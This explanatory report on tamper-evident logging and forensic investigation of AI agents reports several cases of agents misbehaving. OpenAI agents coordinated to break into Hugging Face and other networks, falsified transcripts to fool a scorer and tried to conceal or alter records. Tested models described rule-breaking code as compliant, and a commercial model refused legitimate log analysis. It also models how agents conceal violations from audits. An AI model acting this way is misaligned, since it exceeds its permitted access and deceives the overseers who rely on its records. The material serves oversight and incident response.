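AI reviewers are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which means they may follow an instruction that appears inside a record. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is reviewing as one stream of text. The bank can limit the damage by letting an AI reviewer raise alarms but not close them, edit records or use the bank's tools.

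The reviewer may also refuse to read the record. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) warns that a model with safety training may be unable to assess a transcript that contains harmful content. In its tests, a refusal ended the audit, so the reviewer never assessed the later actions. Transcripts of attacks are especially likely to contain harmful content, so the reviewer may fail on the runs that matter most. An operator should treat a refusal as an alarm and pass the transcript to a person.

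The same paper tests a cheaper form of AI review, in which the AI reads only the runs that a quick check has flagged as suspicious. In two simulated systems, this cut the amount of text the AI processed by 82% and 86% and missed no attacks. These were small demonstrations, and in a real system the AI will never see anything the quick check misses.

The agent's own summary of its work needs the same caution. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on programming tasks that they could pass by breaking the rules. In 22% of their reports, the models described rule-breaking code as compliant. Reviewers' summaries can be wrong too. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigators had this worry about the AI tools they used on the July transcripts.

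### More audits and better concealment

So far we have assumed that the agent behaves the same however closely the bank watches it. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) drop that assumption in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their model, a provider audits an agent's runs at random and penalises the violations it detects. The agent knows how likely an audit is and can spend effort on concealing what it did. They find that more auditing deters some violations but leads agents that still break the rules to hide their violations better.

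A simplified version with invented numbers makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that breaking a rule earns an agent g points and that hiding it costs k points. The provider audits a share a of all runs, an audit detects the violation with probability d, and detection costs the agent S points. On average, the violation is worth:

g − k − (a × d × S)

The agent follows the rules if this is negative. Let the penalty S be 20 points. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time. Concealment costs 4 points and reduces that to 10%. The table gives the value of a violation to two agents, one with little to gain and one with a lot:

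| Choice | 10% of runs audited | 50% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 3 points, in the open | 1.2 | −6 |
| Gain of 3 points, concealed | −1.2 | −2 |
| Gain of 10 points, in the open | 8.2 | 1 |
| Gain of 10 points, concealed | 5.8 | 5 |

When the provider audits 10% of runs, both agents break the rule openly. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time, so the chance of catching the second agent is 10% × 90% = 9%. If the provider raises the audit rate to 50%, the first agent stops breaking the rule, but the second starts concealing its violations. An audit detects a concealed violation only 10% of the time, so the chance of catching the second agent falls to 50% × 10% = 5%. A provider that counted only the violations it caught might wrongly conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

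A larger penalty can solve this. Fines for people can't usefully exceed what they are able to pay, but a provider writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes. At 1,000 points, auditing 7% of runs would deter both agents. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- *The evidence survives concealment.* If the second agent could erase all evidence for 6 points, it would keep 4 points however large the penalty and however frequent the audits.
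- *The agent can't find out in advance which runs the provider will audit.* If it could learn this for 2 points, it would break the rule only in the other runs. The provider would then have to audit about 80% of runs to deter it, and a larger penalty wouldn't reduce that share.
- *The penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.*

The first condition gives the economic reason for the measures in this section that keep records out of an agent's reach. When that condition does not hold, the provider has to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder.

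The model holds only if the agent understands the odds and acts on them, and if penalties in training change what it prefers. Gans and Holden accept that a formal penalty may not affect the agent's choices. Concealment may also use none of the agent's own resources if the agent does it on the provider's computers. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, stresses that its results are theoretical predictions, not measurements of real agents.

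The little experimental evidence available is mixed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a threat of review deterred only one of the main models tested, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped all of them from cheating. This fits poorly with a model of agents that weigh penalties. It also seems to conflict with Jing's finding that instructions barely helped, although Jing's models judged commands written by someone else, while these models chose how to do their own work. The agents in this experiment could not tamper with their logs, so it can't test the prediction about erasing evidence.

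Gans and Holden apply their model to the July incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents earned credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, in which case they would lose no more than the credit for the task. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse for them than giving up. One remedy is to give an agent some credit for stopping and reporting that it can't do the task by permitted means.

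Some agents also developed ways to make records of their commands misleading. But according to Gans and Holden, the evidence of the main violation withstood attempts to alter it. They attribute the failure to the size of the penalty and the timing of the choice of audit, both of which OpenAI controlled.

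## How do investigators establish what happened when the records are in doubt?

After a failed hash check, an investigator knows that a log has changed, but not what really happened. She may have to find out using other parts of the same log. A careful investigation goes roughly like this:

1. *Copy the records.* She copies everything before a repair or routine deletion can destroy it, hashes the copies, and works only on those.
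2. *Set one clock.* If ten credit queries appear in both the bank's log and the bureau's, and the bureau's times are always 40 seconds later, she subtracts 40 seconds from every time in the bureau's log.
3. *List the sources and who controlled each.* Two logs that the same administrator could edit count as one source.
4. *Compare independent records*, event by event, as in the reconciliation of tool calls.
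5. *Mark the gaps*, so that nobody later mistakes missing records for evidence that nothing happened.
6. *Grade each conclusion.* She supposes that each source in turn is false and looks at what evidence is left.

If record 4 in the loan case is a forgery, the investigator can still establish that the query contained the wrong date of birth, because the bureau has its own log. But only the bank's approval screen recorded the loan officer's click at 16:40. If that record is false, she has no evidence that the officer approved the refusal.

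### Two halves of one break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the method, because both the attackers' side and the victim had records. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some exercises turned out to be impossible by the permitted route, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found one another on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

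Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an AI agent system, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI had not yet identified itself as the source. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI over activity inside its own network, but at first nobody connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains how the companies made the connection the next day. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

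OpenAI and Hugging Face had each collected their evidence before comparing it. A false record at OpenAI could not have caused OpenAI's server name to appear in Hugging Face's findings, so the matching name is strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

It also depended on OpenAI having kept the files. Responders have to stop an attack as well as investigate it, and rebuilding a compromised machine erases whatever evidence is still on it. In an earlier episode, agents took over an internal software server. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and preserved its storage.

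But records are of little use if the right people don't understand them. OpenAI staff had noticed agents using a message board around 26 May and again on 27 June. When testing resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the agents' use of it meant.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, separately from the review of its monitoring described earlier. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

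OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. This excluded the first message boards in May, the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the excluded parts were arguably more important than those covered, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished.

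OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general terms of the visit. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

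The data improved a great deal between visits. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. For that visit and a second one in August, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds the activity the searcher already knows to look for. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI finally supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because they mentioned the message board. The two sets overlapped and totalled about 1,300 transcripts.

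The team corrected at least one basic mistake using the fuller set of records. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published account would presumably have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

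### Times, gaps and altered records

The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. Without those times, the team couldn't tell which agent had found something first and which had copied it. They estimated the times and checked their method against exact times OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Their graphs of activity by hour or day are probably reliable, but the order of two actions a few seconds apart may not be.

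The message board gave the investigators a second record of the same events, with more than 70,000 messages and files. To estimate how many transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had short gaps or stopped early, so the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

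A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if the team had found all 100 messages, the sampling formula given earlier shows that it could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a gap of more than about 3%. The board held roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files, so up to about 1,900 could have come from agents whose transcripts the team never received. The test also can't detect agents that communicated only outside the board. The team found some messages outside the main board, but thought they were a small minority.

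The agents started the board on 8 July and could have changed it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system it ran on and could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try this earlier and fail, and they think the agents had little reason to do it. But the team had no transcripts from the days when tampering would have been easiest, so they can't rule it out.

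The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. In the cases the team saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not human investigators. The team looked for subtler falsification and found none. Successful tampering might leave no trace, but the team argues that agents were unlikely to have gone from small, obvious experiments to perfect concealment without some attempts in between, which the team would expect to have noticed.

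### AI analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

Much of that work was poor. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described how an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.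 In the New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Wijk said the main problem was that the AI was "very credulous".

Bias of this kind is harder to correct than random mistakes, because a second check by the same model is likely to have the same bias. The bias could have made the agents look more honest, or better coordinated, than they were. The team spot-checked what they could, but the agents' messages were full of private jargon and made little sense out of context. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody could have read that much material by hand in the time available.

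According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said the researchers don't believe the AI analysts lied to them but have no way to confirm it. A future team could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis, and by slipping in a few transcripts that people had already checked by hand.

Hugging Face staff asked a commercial model to analyse the logs during the attack, but it refused because the work involved cybersecurity. They switched to an open model on their own machines, according to Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*. Losey, who writes about electronic evidence, recommends preserving any AI analysis along with the raw records, because a court might need to know which model produced a finding, how it was set up and what data it had.

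He also warns against trusting names in a log. Any agent could post to the message board under any name, as one of the agents pointed out. An investigator therefore has to trace a message back to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, as METR's team did, before attributing it to anyone.

### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face published its own reconstruction on 27 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the extract reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. The busiest was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about 44%.

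METR's team found that traffic on the message board also peaked on 11 July. They found that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, which matches Hugging Face's account.

This agreement is useful, but Hugging Face's timeline is less independent than it looks. Its investigators rebuilt the actions from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox, and the agents might have been able to alter those logs. By 27 July the two companies had also been exchanging information for a week. The METR and OpenAI reports are even less independent of each other, because OpenAI supplied the data for METR's report and used METR's findings in its own. The matches of 20 July are better evidence than any later agreement between published reports.

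The accounts differ on the agents' motive. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to cheat the test and had worked out that the company might be hosting the solutions. Wijk and colleagues at METR agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but think they mainly wanted information about how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's account is more convincing because its team had the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did, although AI analysts did most of the reading for METR.

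Grading the main conclusions, by supposing that the best evidence for each is false, gives roughly this result:

| Conclusion | Main evidence | What is left without it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Files that OpenAI recovered | Hugging Face's own findings, including OpenAI's server name | Strong |
| The attack peaked on 11 July | Message board and transcripts | Hugging Face's daily counts | Fairly strong |
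| About 700 agents took part | Message board and transcripts, both from OpenAI | Signs of a very large attack, but no count of agents | Moderate |
| They mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Written reasoning, mostly read by AI | Hugging Face's inference that they wanted the solutions | Tentative |
| Nobody altered the message board before OpenAI copied it | Transcripts up to 13 July | Almost nothing | Weak |

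### When the evidence has expired

Outsiders who have only public records can establish much less. On 1 October 2026 the forensics firm Asymmetric Security published *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), the results of a 48-hour investigation into other activity by OpenAI's agents. The investigators used only public data to study how the agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They found that agents had got into staging sites, the private test versions that organisations build before they publish a website.

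Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents targeted 55 websites and that most of the data they collected was public. She notes that no outside expert had confirmed the firm's findings.

Some of the records had disappeared or were private. The agents passed data through a messaging service that deletes messages after 12 hours by default, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). Asymmetric could tell that data had probably left some sites, but not what the data were, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive information.

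The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* reports that Asymmetric also could not determine whether the agents had meant to hide anything, although the headline is more definite. An agent might choose a service because it erases records, or because its other tools can't download the file it needs, and the public traces would be the same in both cases. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed consisted of routine research tasks.

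The records that could settle these questions belong to different organisations. OpenAI has the agents' reasoning logs, which might show why they chose those services, and the targeted organisations have some records of what the agents opened, according to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, which relays a Financial Times report. The companies whose services the agents used may have more. On the first day, an investigator should ask all of them to preserve what they have, before working out which records she needs, because some will expire within hours.

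Smalley reports that fuller information about one target, Australia's Medicare system, shows the agents accessed non-public data there. OpenAI's own review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs $500,000 a day, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*. So the public evidence probably understates what the agents did, although nobody outside OpenAI can yet say by how much.

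### A crash record that Tesla could not find

OpenAI acknowledged that its records existed, but in *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla said it could not find a record that the plaintiffs wanted. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in the Florida Keys and killed Naibel Benavides. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the "collision snapshot", data that included what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, according to The Spokesman-Review.

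The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had received the snapshot almost immediately. According to Electrek (2025), which is strongly critical of Tesla and draws on the trial transcript, within about three minutes of the crash the car packed the data into one file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs' expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted data from the car after the crash (Bolado, 2025).

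Tesla said the data could not be found. One of its software engineers testified that he could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved (Bolado, 2025, *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*). He thought it was probably an accident. Tesla also denied nearly all of the lawsuit's allegations and said that drivers must be ready to take over at all times (Fortune, 2025).

With the record missing, the plaintiffs turned to the car's Autopilot computer. They gave a forensic copy of it to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had experience recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to the Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025), he found key data marked for deletion within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Working from a copy mattered because, the plaintiffs' expert warned, switching on the original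 computer would start automatic processes, possibly including a software update, that could damage the snapshot.

The recovered data are good evidence that Tesla received the snapshot, but much weaker evidence that anyone there hid it. The car deleted its own copy within three minutes because it was programmed to, and a large company can lose a file on its servers through carelessness. To establish intent, an investigator would need Tesla's internal records of who searched for the file, where they looked and what they found, which Tesla also controls. The case ended in a $243 million ruling against the company, but a finding that Tesla was partly responsible for the crash doesn't establish why the data went missing.

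The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account only because the car's computer had survived and they had a copy of its contents. The refused loan applicant has no such device, and apart from the credit bureau's log, nearly all the evidence about her application is on machines the bank controls. She may need a legal right to see that evidence.

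## What do laws and standards require of those who keep AI logs?

The refused applicant's lawyer wants record 4, the credit query with the wrong date of birth. To get an unaltered copy, he needs the bank to have made the record, kept it until he asked, and protected it from tampering in the meantime. These are three separate duties, though people often confuse them. A law can require a bank to create a log without setting how long the bank must keep it, and can require both logging and retention without stopping an administrator from editing the log.

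### Making and keeping logs under the EU AI Act

The bank lends in pounds, but suppose it also has a branch in Dublin. The EU's AI Act then applies to that branch. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use one. The Act's logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

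Under the European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- monitoring by the *provider*, the company that developed the system, after the system goes on the market
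- monitoring by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 also lists what logs must contain at a minimum, such as the time of each use and the database searched. It has no such list for loans, so the bank must judge whether record 4 is relevant. A log of final decisions alone would probably not be enough, because nobody could use it to notice that the agent was looking up the wrong people.

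Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. The Act prescribes no log format, according to the website Claw Times. Both articles apply only to logs under the organisation's own control. If the bank rents its model from a vendor, the only reliable evidence for record 3 may be in a log that the vendor controls, which Article 26(6) does not require the bank to keep.

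Six months is long enough for many investigations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, describes some recent delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Six months of logs would have covered all three incidents, but the 30-day logs that hampered Microsoft's investigation in 2023 would not have covered any of them.

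But lawsuits over loans can start years after the decision. Partly for this reason, both articles also require financial institutions to keep their AI logs as part of the documents that EU financial law already requires, which they must often keep for several years.

None of these duties binds the Dublin branch yet. They were due to apply to lending systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them a few days before that date. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that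 already have their own EU safety rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempted most systems already in use on the starting date until their design changed significantly. An agent that the bank launched this year might therefore stay outside the logging rules well beyond 2027.

### Does the Act require tamper evidence?

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't mention hashes, signatures, separate storage or any other protection against tampering. The bank could comply with the wording of all three even if it kept its loan log in an ordinary file that every administrator could edit.

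A lawyer could still argue that such a file falls short of Article 12, which requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, because nobody can reliably trace a decision through a log that the bank may have rewritten. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That might cover an intruder who attacks the logging software, but it is much harder to apply to the bank's own management, which is neither unauthorised nor a third party. Until a court or regulator interprets these articles, neither a bank nor an applicant can safely assume that they require tamper evidence.

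In EU law, the duty to protect most of these records comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Anyone who holds personal data must protect it against unauthorised use and accidental loss or damage, with measures suited to the risk. The loan log is full of personal data, so the bank must control who can read and change it. The GDPR leaves the choice of measures to the bank, and it does not protect logs that contain no personal data, such as the log of an agent running a warehouse.

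### NIST's control for protecting logs

US government standards separate the three duties more clearly. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) has separate controls for making audit records (AU-12), keeping them (AU-11) and protecting them (AU-9). AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen staff when it detects any of these. Audit information includes the log's settings, so the control would cover an engineer who shortens the retention period.

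Organisations can add seven enhancements to the basic control. NIST recommends some of them according to how much harm a failure of the system could do:

| Part of AU-9 | What it requires | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Protection and alerts | All systems |
| Enhancement 1 | Write-once hardware | Optional |
| Enhancement 2 | Copies on a physically separate system | High-impact systems |
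| Enhancement 3 | Cryptographic protection of integrity | High-impact systems |
| Enhancement 4 | Only some administrators can manage logging | Moderate- and high-impact systems |
| Enhancement 5 | Two people must approve moving or deleting records | Optional |
| Enhancement 6 | Read-only access for chosen privileged users | Optional |
| Enhancement 7 | Storage on a machine with a different operating system | Optional |

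Enhancement 4 would keep most of the staff away from the logging controls. It would also keep the loan agent away, because NIST's definition of a user includes a program acting on a person's behalf. Enhancement 5 would have made it harder for one employee to delete records alone. However, it covers only moving and deleting, so a single administrator could still edit a record in place unless the other enhancements prevented it.

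Even together, AU-9's seven enhancements don't require anyone outside the organisation to hold a log head. The bank can own both the separate system in enhancement 2 and the signing key in enhancement 3. AU-9 therefore protects well against intruders and individual employees, but the bank's management could follow every part of it and still order the logs rewritten.

SP 800-53 is mandatory for most US federal systems and voluntary for a private bank. NIST wrote it for computer systems in general and is now adapting its advice to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, sets priorities for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. In December 2025 NIST was still developing more detailed guidance in the form of *overlays*, which adjust the SP 800-53 controls for AI and identify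 the most important ones. Megas and colleagues note that current requirements stay in force until the new publications are complete, so a federal agency with an AI agent has to use the general version of AU-9.

### What US agencies must do by 2027

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies more specific orders. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum of 22 May, replaced a 2021 policy that had made agencies keep vast quantities of logs without clear use. The new memorandum covers every system that an agency or its contractors run, apart from national security systems. An agency's AI agent falls under it like any other software. It sets four levels of performance, each with its own rules for keeping and protecting logs:

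| Level | Keeping | Protecting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrievable for 6 months | Logs are stored | 120 days |
| 2 | Retrievable for 12 months | Encrypted in storage | 180 days |
| 3 | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Also encrypted in transit and "regularly hashed for veracity" | 320 days |
| 4 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | Access granted only when needed, regular reviews of permissions, two approvals for disposing of old logs | None |

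The retention rules are slightly inconsistent. An appendix requires every agency to keep logs searchable for six months, but the table above doesn't require this until Level 4, which has no deadline.

The deadlines run from the day CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a detailed design for agencies to follow. OMB asked for that design within 90 days, by 20 August. In *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, Zorz (2026) reported on 24 August that CISA wants agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack happens. If the guidance Zorz describes is the required design, the Level 3 deadline is in early July 2027.

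The Level 3 hashing rule comes closer than anything else in these binding texts to requiring tamper evidence by name. But OMB doesn't specify who should hold the hashes, how often "regularly" is, or who should compare them with the logs. An agency could therefore comply by storing each hash beside its log file, where an intruder could replace it.

Level 3 also allows some logs to be missing. Agencies must inventory at least 90% of a system's hardware and software, and have the required logs for at least 90% of the items listed. That guarantees logs for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the total. The other 19% could include an agent that somebody launched without telling the inventory team.

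### When an agent interferes with its own log

Two recent sets of voluntary government guidance deal specifically with agents. In April 2026, NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which it published with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The announcement warns that agents' opacity makes accountability hard to trace and complicates auditing, and it recommends rigorous monitoring and human oversight. These measures are sensible, but a company can adopt both and still leave its logs editable.

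On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires this wording in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

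The practices are built around the *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's rules, controls or security measures. How the guidance classifies tampering with a log therefore depends on who was behind it:

- If the loan agent switches off its own log to get a task done, that is a control incident.
- If it does so because an applicant hid an instruction in her payslips, NIST, NSA and CISA count the action as instructed, so they don't treat it as the main cause of a control incident.
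- If an engineer edits the log, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because he has damaged the integrity of the information.

The bank may be unable to tell the first two apart until it has investigated, and it needs an intact log to investigate. It would do better to treat every unexplained change to a log the same way at first and classify it later.

Two of the ten practices bear directly on audit records: validating and securing the monitors, and collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, and should confirm that logging works before restarting them. The guidance thus favours stopping agents over running them without a record, at least during training and testing. According to the National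 Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it also recommends independent external auditors, which AU-9 does not.

The Mitiga executive objects that the practices are written for AI companies and neglect the organisations whose systems the agents reach. By the executive's count, about half of the recent incidents affected an outside party. The TechRadar piece also criticises the guidance for leaving out the accounts and access keys through which agents act, although it names four other places to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network). It advises companies to rely on the logs of the systems that received an agent's requests and to treat the agent's own report of its actions as only a claim. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but the credit bureau's log in the loan case illustrates its value.

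The three duties look like this across the main rules:

| Rules | Make a log | Keep it | Protect it | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | At least 6 months | Not mentioned in the logging articles | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR | No general duty | No longer than necessary | Yes, for personal data | Most organisations that handle personal data in the EU |
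| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes | For a period the organisation sets | Yes, in AU-9 | Most US federal systems |
| OMB memorandum | Yes | 12 months from Level 2 | Encryption from Level 2, hashes from Level 3 | US federal agencies |
| October 2026 practices | Monitor agents' activity | Retain evidence of incidents | Secure the monitors | Nobody |

### No settled format for agent logs

A technical standard could supply the details that the laws leave out. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging in AI systems, and circulated a draft in 2025. Following the finished standard would not automatically satisfy the AI Act, because companies can presume that they comply with the Act only if they follow a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal.

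MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to study how logging should change for AI. The study could lead NIST to update its log-management guidance with advice on tracing where data came from and on evidence for investigations.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) offers a more detailed proposal, a log format for AI agents, but it has no official standing. It was submitted as a draft to the IETF, where anyone may post one. No IETF working group had adopted it, and its first version was due to expire on 29 September 2026 unless renewed. A vendor that advertises compliance with an "IETF standard" based on this draft is therefore overstating the draft's status.

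The draft also misdescribes Article 12(2) of the AI Act as requiring logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The article contains only the three purposes described earlier.

The format's design has some good features. Every record must have eleven fields, including the time, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action and its outcome. A hash chain links the records, with fixed rules for writing the data. But the model's name is an optional field, so the bank could leave out most of record 3 and still follow the format. Signatures are also optional. None of the draft's five verification steps compares the log with a head held elsewhere, so an unsigned log with a rebuilt chain would pass all five.

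To protect privacy, Sharif stores hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the data. In the loan case, record 4 would contain only a hash of the credit query, so an investigator could not read the wrong date of birth directly. If she knew everything else in the query, she could hash it with each possible date until one matched. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so a computer would finish in well under a second. An employee could discover a customer's date of birth in the same way, so the hash offers little privacy here. The credit file that came back is too long to guess, so its contents would be lost if nobody had kept the original.

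### Keeping records versus erasing them

Data protection law limits how long organisations can keep logs that contain personal data. The GDPR allows them to keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as their purposes require, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

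Once the logging rules apply, if the applicant asks the bank to erase her records two months after the refusal, the bank can decline because the law requires it to keep them. After six months, it needs another reason to keep them, such as the retention rules for financial documents or the need to defend itself in a lawsuit, for which the GDPR makes an exception. When it has no such reason, the bank must delete the records or remove everything that identifies her.

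A bank could use these rules as an excuse to destroy evidence. If it deletes record 4 shortly before a complaint arrives, it can claim that it was respecting the applicant's privacy, and an outsider would struggle to disprove that. The bank can avoid suspicion by setting its deletion schedule in advance and giving the regulator a copy. It should also suspend deletion for any application as soon as somebody disputes the decision.

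Deleting a record also breaks an ordinary hash chain. Sharif proposes a *tombstone*, a marker that replaces the deleted contents and preserves the chain. An auditor can then see that a record once existed, but not whether the bank had a good reason to remove it. Alternatively, the bank can encrypt each customer's records with a separate key, compute the hashes from the encrypted versions, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The chain still passes every check, but nobody can read the records. This works only if no copy of the key survives in a backup, and the bank should ask its data protection authority whether it accepts the method as erasure.

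### Who looked at her record?

The GDPR also gives the applicant a right to a copy of the personal data that the bank holds about her, which should include the date of birth and the stranger's debts that the agent attributed to her. Requesting this copy may be her lawyer's quickest way to see what record 4 contains. She might also want to know who has read her records. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on that question in June 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank it calls Pankki S.

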